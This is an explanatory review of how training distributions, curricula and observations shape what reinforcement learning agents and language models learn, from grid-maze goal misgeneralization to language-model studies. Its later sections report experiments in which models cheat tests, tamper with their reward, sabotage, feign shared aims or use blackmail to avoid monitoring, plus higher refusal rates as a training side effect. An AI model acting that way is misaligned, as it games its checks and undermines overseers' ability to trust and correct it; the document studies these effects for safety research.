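To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution.

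| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which random sampling worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which is usually under it | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels they kept their skills but applied them to the wrong goal, going to the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use.

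The thresholds are not general rules. CoinRun needed no more than 2%, and Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares above zero. The result for the dish also depended on the agent's observation, in which the researchers had included the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to tempt the agent towards the dish. When they included the dish's position only once, random sampling was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

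Longer training helps a little, as the first theorem suggests, because it reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents that still pursued the dish after 200 million steps gradually stopped as training continued. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1,500 million steps of random sampling did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

### Choosing levels by regret

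Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two regret-based methods, which store levels where the agent seems to perform worse than it could. Both are a kind of curriculum, but they matter here because they increase the share of rare levels in training.

The version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) they used alternates between collecting levels and training on them. It collects levels by drawing new ones from the original distribution, running the agent in them to estimate its regret, and storing those with the highest estimates. It then trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. If the mouse runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, that maze gets a high estimate, so PLR stores it and trains the mouse on it repeatedly until the mouse improves.

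PLR can only reuse levels it has happened to draw. ACCEL, the second method, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. It then stores the edited versions that have high regret. ACCEL can thus turn a single distinguishing maze into many similar ones.

In Cheese in the Corner, both methods prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10%. With exact regret values, ACCEL worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. At that share, random sampling would produce only about 16 distinguishing cheese mazes in a training run of 200 million steps. Regret-based training took about twice as long for the same number of training steps because of the extra simulation, and the trained mouse still handled some cheese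 positions badly.

In these experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or the dish, or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The outcome then depends on the designer's choice of edits, because that choice determines which levels the method can reach.

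### When regret estimates are wrong

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that this would take an optimal policy, which is what training is meant to produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate exact regret only because their mazes are small. For each level of Keys and Chests, their program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

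Practical methods use a substitute, commonly the highest return the agent has ever had in a level minus the return it currently expects. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) also describes this estimate. It works in the cheese maze, where a mouse only has to wander into the cheese once to show that the level is solvable. It works badly in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent that hoards keys is unlikely to get a high return by chance.

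Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.9, but the agent has never scored more than 1 and averages 0.8. The agent's true regret is 2.1, but the estimate is 0.2. In an ordinary level, the agent might average 2.2 and have reached 2.8 once, for an estimate of 0.6. The method would prioritize the ordinary level, although the agent has more to learn from the first. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. Its flexibility was a disadvantage because it filled the store with variations of the wrong levels.

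Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, confirm that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and propose a better one. Another approach replaces regret with learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied its effect on goal misgeneralization. Learnability may not reduce it, because an agent that consistently pursues the proxy may never solve a distinguishing level, which would then get a low learnability score.

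### What the guarantee assumes

Regret-based training is attractive mainly because the designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two other assumptions.

Regret-based selection first requires that training can include levels that distinguish the two goals. It can increase a small share of such levels, but it can't increase a share of zero unless edits to the levels create new kinds. This requirement is easy to meet in a maze generator. It is harder to meet when the situations that would separate the two goals don't arise until deployment, or when the designer can't simulate them.

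The second is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. These levels are unusual situations, where the designer is most likely to have made a mistake in the reward. If the reward is wrong there, a method that selects levels with high regret will train the agent on the mistake more often than random sampling would.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's judgements may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve of instead of to be honest, even if every judgement in training is correct. The two goals lead to different behaviour only where the evaluator would be wrong. Adding those cases to training with the evaluator's own judgements would favour the wrong goal, so the designer would need a better source of reward for them.

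### Lost skill or wrong goal?

Start states are part of the training distribution too, but leaving some out can cause a different kind of failure. The two-legged walker that Reda and colleagues trained from nearly identical poses is an example. They tested it over several ranges of starting joint angles, each time against a walker trained on the same range:

| Share of the permitted joint range in the test | Trained on the same range | Trained on nearly identical poses |
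|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| 50% | 1,792 | 199 |
| 70% | 1,256 | 61 |
| 100% | 585 | 10 |

The narrowly trained walker does worse the further its starting pose is from those it trained on, and nothing in the scores suggests that it is successfully doing something else. With the default survival bonus and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, a walker that had only learned to balance would score close to 1,000. A score of 199 suggests that it usually falls early, and a score of 10 suggests that it falls almost at once.

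Shah and colleagues count a low score as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still has the skills to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training, and its behaviour fits some other goal. The CoinRun agent meets this definition because it gets through the level and runs past the coin. When Shah and colleagues turned the bot-following agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

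Langosco and colleagues tried to measure whether an agent is goal-directed. They compared two explanations of its path through a small grid: it was heading for some square, or it was following fixed rules without a goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.07 when it got stuck after its own starting square had moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

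The distinction affects what a designer should add to training. A wider range of starting poses gives the walker practice at recovering its balance, although Reda and colleagues found that it slowed learning for most bodies. Only levels in which running right misses the coin would help the CoinRun character. Varying its starting pose would not, because it would still find the coin by running right. A wrong goal can also do more damage than a loss of skill, since an agent that keeps its skills can reach states that a clumsy one never would.

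### A small share of training in language models

A language model's developers can't list every conversation it will have, so most of its behaviour in use depends on how training carries over to new situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested how far the influence of a small part of the training data extends. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations designed to bring out beneficial traits. They also trained a comparison model on the standard mix alone, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computing.

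The new conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote the conversations and was told to create realistic conflicts in which neither refusing nor simply helping would be good enough. In one example, a manager wants to update the software of 620 working warehouse robots within 50 minutes to make their lights brighter for a visit. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

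On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The more informative tests were 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built for this purpose, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. The model with the 5% did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three evaluations.

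To check that this wasn't just overlap between training and test subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model whose 5% was entirely about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In a test that tempts models to cheat on impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations in its 5%, gave better answers to health questions.

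As with the 2% of changed levels in CoinRun, a small share of training changed behaviour far outside it. But the reward stayed the same in CoinRun, and here it changed. A model trained on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait-based reward improved significantly on seven. The experiment is therefore evidence that a reward applied in a small part of the training distribution can affect behaviour well beyond it, but not that the choice of conversations carries the designer's intent by itself.

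It is also less clear why the effect spreads in language models than in CoinRun, where the changed levels penalize one identifiable mistake. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training language models strengthens general character traits, which then show up in many situations. They acknowledge that very different evaluations may all depend on something like honesty, so these evaluations could be closer to the training data than they look.

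Along with these gains, the share of requests the model refused rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which both models answered.

A model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. This is less likely in the 16 evaluations that drew on real usage data, and the model improved on 14 of those. But the average gain there was only 3.6 points, so the figure of 9.1 probably overstates the difference users would notice.

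## What can a curriculum teach besides the final task?

The training distribution Λ can change between the first episode and the last. A robot might train in mazes of 5 by 5 squares, then 10 by 10, and finally in the full-sized mazes where it will work. Whether the small mazes affect the finished policy depends on how the robot learns.

An ideal learner would always find the policy with the highest J for the current distribution, so only the last distribution would matter, except that earlier ones may break ties between equally good policies. A neural network instead starts each stage from the policy that the previous stage produced and changes it a little at a time, using experience that this same policy collects.

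Suppose a maze has two routes to the exit and the right-hand one has a slightly higher return. A simple learner adjusts a single number, its preference for right over left, at a speed proportional to

p(1 − p) · Δ

where p is the probability of going right and Δ is the difference in return. For a new learner with p = 0.5, the speed is 0.25Δ. If an earlier stage has trained the robot to go left 99% of the time, it is about 0.01Δ, so the robot unlearns the habit some 25 times more slowly at first. If the two routes are equally good, Δ is zero and training puts no pressure on the habit at all.

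Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar tendency in language models and in large models that control robots. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the policy it started from, measured by how much the model's output probabilities change on that task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given examples, can end up arbitrarily far away, and it erases more of what the model could do before. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to the fact that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current outputs. Developers usually welcome this because they want a model to keep its skills, but unwanted habits can persist for the same reason.

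### Kinds of curriculum

*Task Factorization in Curriculum Learning* (Mirsky, Shperberg and colleagues, 2022) classifies curricula by whether the agent's abilities, the environment or the mission changes between stages. In early stages, a designer can lock some of a robot's joints, remove obstacles from the room, or set only part of the mission.

The simplest kind of curriculum is a series of stages planned by hand. It relies on the designer's judgement of what is easy, which can be wrong. Mirsky and colleagues point out that removing walls from a maze may make it easier by letting the agent move straight to the goal, but adding walls may also make it easier by leaving fewer ways to go wrong. Training on a badly chosen task can lower performance on the final one, which researchers call negative transfer.

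Another kind of curriculum moves the start state. Mirsky and colleagues describe a robot that has to put a disc on a peg. It starts close to the peg, and each later stage starts it further away, until it starts from the intended position. To see why this helps, imagine a maze with ten junctions, each with three ways to go, where one wrong turn ends the attempt. A robot that chooses at random gets out once in 59,049 attempts if it starts at the first junction, but once in three if it starts at the last. When it has learned the last turn, the designer moves the start back by one junction, and the chance of success is again about one in three.

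Moving the start can also express a preference. Suppose two routes lead to the exit, and the shorter one passes through a room where people are working. If the designer moves the start back only along the longer route, the robot reaches the final stage with a firm habit of going that way. It may rarely try the shorter route, even though discounting gives that route a higher return. The curriculum then helps protect the people in the room, although the reward function contains nothing about them. This protection is fragile, because enough exploration would eventually reveal the shorter route.

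In the third kind, a program chooses the tasks during training, usually by how difficult they are for the agent or how fast the agent is improving at them. The designer chooses the program's selection rule, which determines how often each task comes up.

### Two preferences about walking

Reda and colleagues suggest a curriculum that weakens a simulated walker's joints as training progresses. They cite experiments from 2019 in which Abdolhosseini multiplied the standard torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Stronger joints led to higher rewards. With weaker joints the walker was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution, and below some threshold it never learned to walk. But strong joints also tend to produce unnatural movement. The curriculum would therefore start with high torque limits, so that the walker can discover a workable gait, and then gradually lower them, so that it has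 to find a gentler version of that gait.

The reward only partly captures the preference for gentle walking, because a violent gait can make up for the effort penalty by being faster. A low torque limit rules out the most forceful movements at any speed. The limit starts high and falls during training because the walker might not learn to walk under a low limit alone. The early stage may also affect the final gait. If strong joints favour bounding, the walker could end up with a gentle bound instead of a walk. Reda and colleagues proposed this curriculum but did not test it, so it is unknown how much of the early gait would remain.

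Reda and colleagues used a curriculum of start states to keep walkers controlled by target joint angles from settling into standing still. The problem was worst for Walker2D. They first trained it for 180,000 interactions from starting poses drawn from 30% of each joint's permitted range, then switched to the standard, nearly constant starting pose. At 60 actions per second, the first stage lasts about 50 minutes of simulated time.

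A plausible explanation is that one fixed set of targets rarely keeps a walker upright if it starts off balance, so the walker has to learn to move its legs to stay up. The first stage makes recovering from an awkward pose part of the task. The reward increases when the walker stays up and moves forward, but it doesn't distinguish a walker that can catch itself from one that never needs to. For the other bodies, Reda and colleagues made the agents' actions more random instead, which suggests that they saw the wider range of starting poses mainly as an aid to exploration. They don't report results for Walker2D without the first stage.

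### When a program chooses the tasks

Automatic task selection is sometimes hard to avoid. In one set of experiments in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, only 2.7% of random combinations of instructions and mazes were solvable, and agents trained on random combinations solved almost none of the test problems. But a program that selects tasks also replaces the mix of tasks that the designer chose.

This can happen even without a program written for the purpose. GRPO and similar algorithms compare several attempts at the same task with the group's average, so if all of them get the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. When each attempt succeeds with probability p and the score is simply pass or fail, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group score alike is

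p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

Suppose a developer gives equal weight to three types of task, on which the model has different success rates:

| Success rate | Chance that all 16 score alike | Share of the developer's mix | Share of the groups that affect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 33.3% | 58.5% |
| 95% | 44% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| 99% | 85% | 33.3% | 8.7% |

The formula is symmetrical, so it filters out tasks that the model almost never solves as well as those it almost always solves. As it improves, the mix keeps shifting towards tasks the model solves about half the time.

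This makes sense if the aim is to learn as much as possible per hour of computing, but less so if rare failures matter most. For example, if tasks check whether an agent asks before deleting files, asking 99% of the time may not be good enough. A rare failure does count heavily when it occurs. In the common version of GRPO that divides by the spread of the group's scores, a single failure among 15 successes gets a weight of about −3.9, and each success gets about +0.26. Still, about 85% of the groups for these tasks contain no failures and therefore have no effect.

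Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, November 2026) trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as a team of up to nine agents, in 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks. They used groups of 16 attempts and dropped any group in which every attempt scored the same. They ran three curricula at once. The first raised the time limit steadily from 2 hours to just over 5, the second chose the environment, and the third chose the task within it.

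The rule for environments follows progress. For each environment i, the program keeps a running average gᵢ of recent changes in reward, measured relative to how much that reward usually varies. It then draws environments with probability

P(i) ∝ exp(|gᵢ| / 0.1)

An environment with an average of 0.2 is therefore about seven times as likely to be drawn as one where the reward is flat. Because the formula uses the absolute value, an environment is also drawn more often when the model is getting worse at it. This gives some protection against forgetting, but it acts slowly. The average reflects about 140 steps of a 200-step run, and the program limits the influence of any single step. If the average starts at zero, even the largest drop in reward that the program can register makes an environment only about 1.5 times as likely to be drawn next. A skill that the model loses gradually might get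 little extra practice before training ends.

Within an environment, the program first draws tasks it has never used, then mostly favours those on which the 16 attempts differed most in score. It counts a task whose attempts all scored the same as zero. By the end of the run, the model had trained on 30,509 different tasks, or 1.4% of those available, mainly because of the length of the run. The list of 2.2 million tasks is therefore a poor guide to what the model practised, which depended heavily on the sampling rules. Zarov and colleagues report that environments came up less often as the model's performance in them levelled off, but they don't report what the model would have learned without the curricula.

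Other developers remove easy tasks before training starts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) took out programming problems that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could solve in one try. They also skipped groups with identical scores. They said they filtered for efficiency, but removing easy problems can also increase the advantage of cheating. If a model can always pass by cheating, cheating adds only 0.1 to its average reward on problems where honest work passes 90% of the time, but 0.95 where honest work passes 5% of the time. This did no harm in their experiment, which was meant to produce cheating, but a developer who wants honest solutions might apply the same filter.

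### When selection changes the best policy

In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) worked out when changing the mix of levels changes which policy is best. If the agent can tell from its observations exactly which level it is in, it can choose the best action for that level however common the level is, provided every level still comes up sometimes. If something important stays hidden, the agent has to rely on how often each possibility occurred in training, and the curriculum's selection of levels distorts those frequencies.

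In the simplest test, the agent ends each level by choosing between an apple and a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't see which. A correct apple is worth 3 and a correct banana 10. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, so always choosing it returns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana returns 0.3 × 10 = 3, which makes the banana the better choice. But if a selection program raises the share of apple levels to 80%, the apple returns 2.4 and the banana 2. The agent should then choose the apple, which will be the wrong choice once the original frequencies return.

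To reach the fruit, the agent had to get through up to eight rooms with locked doors, which is hard to learn without a curriculum. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels levelled off at a return of about 1. Agents trained on levels selected automatically by estimated regret did even worse, because the selection kept changing which fruit was the better choice. The best results came from selecting the rooms automatically while keeping the apple the better choice in 70% of levels.

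In a second test, a simulated racing car had to cope with patches of ice that it couldn't see. Ordinary selection chose tracks without ice more often, because they offer higher returns and therefore more room for regret. The resulting cars had the lowest average score on tracks with a realistic amount of ice, 543, compared with 581 for random sampling. Jiang and colleagues introduce the problem with the opposite worry, that a curriculum would include too much ice and make the car too cautious.

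Jiang and colleagues then let the program select tracks freely, but calculated rewards and movements as if ice were as common as it is in reality, given what the car had experienced so far. This raised the score to 616. When each section of track had a 40% chance of ice, cars trained this way scored 195, compared with 95 for random sampling and 43 for ordinary selection. The correction requires the designer to know how common ice really is, and the selection program can't work that out from the reward.

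### A sequence of gameable tasks

A curriculum can also teach a general habit that no single stage was meant to teach. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), for example, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to exploit a flawed reward, starting with mild ones such as sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. They then tested the models in an environment the models had not trained in, where they could tamper with the reward by changing the process that calculates it.

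Some models tampered with their reward although nobody had trained them to. This happened in less than 1% of trials, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments. Retraining the models not to exploit the reward did not eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless. A second review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes how success at easier forms of exploitation made later ones more likely.

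The failure of retraining fits the idea that a network settles near its earlier state. However, these results don't show that the order of the tasks mattered. That would require training another model on the same tasks in random order and comparing the two. The tasks also had flawed rewards, so the curriculum wasn't the only source of the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* rates the study as weak support for the claim that models exploit rewards in this way, because the sequence of tasks was artificial and might not arise in ordinary training.

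In a less artificial study in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that learned to cheat in programming environments used in the company's real training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the cheating was associated with wider misbehaviour, including sabotage and pretending to share the developers' aims. The models were not trained on a sequence of increasingly serious tasks, so a habit of cheating can spread without one.

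Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated this work with four openly available models. When the prompt described the possible cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, and the models learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 artificial documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither of the GPT-OSS models did. The Olmo models had not been trained as assistants before they were trained on the documents, whereas OpenAI had already fully trained the GPT-OSS models. This difference might explain the result, but the models differ in many other ways.

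Wider misbehaviour was less consistent. Golechha and colleagues compared each model with a control that had the same reinforcement learning but no opportunity to cheat. In the version with documents, the larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its control. One run of the smaller model had the highest rate of all, 12.8% across the tests, but its control had also become more prone to misbehave. Most of the increase came from a single test about framing a colleague. Two of the four models had already become worse after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so preparing a model for an experiment can also act as a stage of the curriculum.

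If earlier stages affect later ones, a developer might first teach a model that cheating on a test is acceptable and isn't a sign of bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on programming problems whose incorrect tests they could pass only by cheating. The cheating still led to wider misbehaviour. An earlier stage can teach a model to repeat an idea without changing how later training affects the model.

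### Speed or content?

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of ordering the text from which language models first learn. The models went through the same phases in every order and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. This supports the view that a curriculum only makes learning faster, and that any lasting difference comes from the final task. But those models learned from a fixed collection of text, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the current policy helps determine what experience the agent collects next.

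To tell whether a curriculum changes what a model learns or only how fast it learns, researchers have to compare models that do equally well on the final task and look for differences elsewhere. If the curriculum affected only speed, there shouldn't be any. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran this kind of test on copies of a small language model. Before training the copies as assistants, they gave each one a different last portion of text, which made up about 1% of its training text up to that point. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on text about harmful requests, with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers.

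After identical training as assistants, the two copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. Lu and colleagues then gave both copies the same further training, on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had read web pages and by 24.0 in the one that had read about safety. When the further training was instead reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the one that had read about safety lost far fewer of its refusals.

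A difference in speed can't easily explain this, because the copies were equally good at what they had been trained to do. Lu and colleagues also gave two copies the same two portions of text in opposite orders, and the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. They changed the order of text, not of reinforcement learning tasks, and the effect almost disappeared when the last portion was a much smaller share of the total. The result therefore shows that order can affect what a model learns, but not how often this happens in a curriculum of tasks. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained by different methods to the same accuracy responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning afterwards.

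The results of Jiang and colleagues are a separate argument against the reply. As long as selection distorts the frequency of something the agent can't see, the best policy for the selected levels differs from the best one for real use, so training for longer only brings the agent closer to the wrong policy.

A curriculum can affect which behaviour a developer ends up with by changing how soon the model learns to hack its reward. *SimHack* (2026) compared eight ways of ordering similar programming tasks, some of them designed to delay reward hacking. A simulation predicted which orders would lead to hacking sooner, and its ranking agreed well with real training runs (a rank correlation of 0.79). The orders chosen with the simulation's help did delay hacking. Even if every order would eventually have led to hacking, a delay gives the model more time to learn honest solutions before the developer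 stops training, whether at the first signs of hacking or when the budget runs out.

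## What do the agent's observations, including its prompt, tell it?

An agent's observations determine which of the situations in its curriculum it can tell apart. An agent without memory has to act the same way in any two states that look the same to it, even if the reward function assigns them very different rewards.

Suppose the maze robot can save time by cutting through a room where someone is asleep in 5% of episodes. Cutting through adds 0.4 to its return, and the designer subtracts 5 if it wakes the sleeper. The robot's camera can't see into the room, so the robot must make the same choice whether or not anyone is there. Cutting through raises its return by an average of 0.4 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.15, so the robot always does it and wakes someone in one episode out of 20. If the designer doubles the penalty, the average becomes −0.1 and the robot never uses the room, even though it is empty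 in 95% of episodes. Changing the penalty can't make the robot enter only when the room is empty, but adding a sensor that detects people can, even with the original reward. An agent may also need to observe the time left in an episode, as the agents without a clock showed.

Adding an observation can cause the opposite problem. Training reinforces any use of an observation that works in the training levels, whether or not the designer intended it. If every exit in the training mazes has a lamp above it, a robot that can see lamps may learn to walk towards lamps rather than exits. A robot whose camera doesn't register lamps can't make this mistake, so a designer can also convey intent by leaving an observation out.

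### Extra observations for simulated walkers

Walking is roughly periodic, so Reda and colleagues gave some of their simulated bodies a kind of clock. This phase variable runs from 0 to 2π over each cycle of the movement:

φ = 2πt / T

Here t is the time since the cycle began and T is its length. They estimated the phase φ from a controller they had already trained. The network received sin φ and cos φ instead of φ, which avoids the jump from 2π back to 0 at the end of each cycle. It received them at every layer, because networks in earlier work had often ignored a phase supplied only at the input.

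With the phase variable, Hopper learned faster but ended with a similar return, and the half-cheetah did not improve. Reda and colleagues explain that the phase only summarises the joint angles and velocities, which the agent could already observe. When they added the positions of the joints in space, which are also redundant, a simulated humanoid learned faster but reached the same final performance, and Walker2D hardly changed.

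By contrast, removing signals about which parts of the body touch the ground lowered the final reward of the four-legged ant, which has six points of contact, but didn't change the final returns of Hopper, Walker2D and the half-cheetah, which have one, two and four. In principle, any added observation can make learning easier, but it can change which policy is best only if the agent couldn't work it out from the other observations.

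A designer can also remove information without meaning to. Reda and colleagues took a trained policy, removed its output layer and used the remaining layers to process a new agent's observations. The new agent learned as fast as usual at first but levelled off earlier. Their explanation is that the old network had specialised in the states its own policy visited, so it represented other states poorly.

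These comparisons show that the phase variable did not improve the final return, but they don't show whether it changed the gait. Two hoppers with the same return can move differently, and a phase variable with a short cycle might encourage quick, short hops.

### A list of valid actions

The designer of an environment for language model agents decides what text the agent sees after each action. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Scores in those four usually rose a little, by an average of just over 3 points. The main exception was the larger model trained in BabyAI, a grid world with short tasks such as picking up an object. Its score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

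BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list, reasoned less well over long tasks as a result, and failed to use valid actions when the list was missing. This would make the list a shortcut of the kind the lamps provided. But their own scores fit the explanation only in part:

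| Tested in | 3B model before | 3B model after BabyAI | 7B model before | 7B model after BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 61.8 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| WebShop | 15.3 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 10.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 13.2 | 4.5 | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 14.5 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 23.7 | 22.6 | 31.2 | 29.4 |

None of the last four environments provides a list, so an agent that depended on having one should have done worse in all four. The larger model did much worse only on WebShop, and the smaller model's score there nearly doubled.

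A student project later tested the explanation directly. It trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, one with the list of valid actions at every step and the other with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. When both had the list in the test, success in BabyAI rose from 27.3% to 32.1% for the model trained with the list and 32.3% for the model trained without it. When the students withheld the list, success fell by 4.8 and 4.2 percentage points, so training with the list had created little extra dependence on it. Both models succeeded in 1.3% of ALFWorld games, the same as before training, and adding a list of valid actions to ALFWorld made no difference.

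This is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation holds for the most striking result. With a success rate of 1.3%, performance in ALFWorld had almost no room to get worse. The students also trained each version only once and did not test the 7-billion-parameter model or WebShop, the combination in which Xi and colleagues saw the sharp fall. The students think the real cause is that BabyAI rewards going straight to a visible object, a habit that fails in tasks with several stages. If so, the training distribution matters more here than the observations.

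### Permission to cheat

A language model's prompt is part of its observation, and it usually describes the model's role, who is asking and what counts as success. Through earlier training, the model already associates such descriptions with many kinds of behaviour, so a sentence in the prompt can change what the model learns from a reward, even if the reward is calculated the same way.

The best-known example comes from the Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that cheated at programming also misbehaved more widely. *Shallow Beliefs*, by Jose and Stastny, recounts that MacDiarmid's team also trained models with an extra line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that presented this cheating, known as reward hacking, as acceptable during training. These models still cheated, but the misbehaviour did not spread. This technique, called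 inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy the team tried.

Anthropic's models and training environments are not public, so Jose and Stastny built a smaller version of the experiment. The experiment used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by ending the program before they ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The system prompt described these tricks. They then trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, five times in each of three conditions:

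- with the prompt as described
- with an added statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case"
- in a version of the environment where the tricks did not work.

To measure wider misbehaviour, they averaged ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another language model tried to draw out bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop people from introducing a system to monitor it, or frame a colleague to gain influence.

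Models trained without the added statement ended up cheating almost every time, and the five runs had misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the statement also cheated, but their scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The training problems and the way to earn reward were the same with and without the statement, so the wording of the prompt probably caused the difference.

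### Why permission might limit the spread

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain the effect in terms of surprise. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In one demonstration, they used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

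In a simplified account of this kind of training, the pressure to make an answer more likely is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a prompt raises the probability that the model uses Spanish from 1% to 99%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so the model learns very little about using Spanish without the prompt.

The prompt has to describe the behaviour. In an experiment with insecure code, Tan and colleagues prevented wider misbehaviour with a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error. A similar prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not work. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), suggests trying several prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour. This advice fits the explanation based on surprise.

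Something similar could happen in reinforcement learning. To raise a model's cheating rate from 1% to 99%, training has to multiply the odds of cheating by about 9,800. If the prompt already makes the model cheat 90% of the time, training only has to multiply the odds by 11, and this smaller change to the model should have fewer side effects.

But the amount of change can't be the whole explanation. The models that Jose and Stastny first trained on documents in favour of reward hacking learned to cheat sooner than the others, yet they misbehaved more, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. If only surprise mattered, they should have misbehaved less.

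Jose and Stastny suggest that misbehaviour spreads because a model's earlier training links reward hacking with bad character. The documents may have strengthened this link by mentioning hacking so often. In a further experiment, they trained a model on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not seem to make. After this model learned to cheat, it argued from consequences more often when answering ethical questions. This supports the idea that the same cheating, under the same reward, can change a model's other behaviour in different ways depending on what the model associates with cheating. A statement in the prompt may work by changing those associations while the model is learning to cheat.

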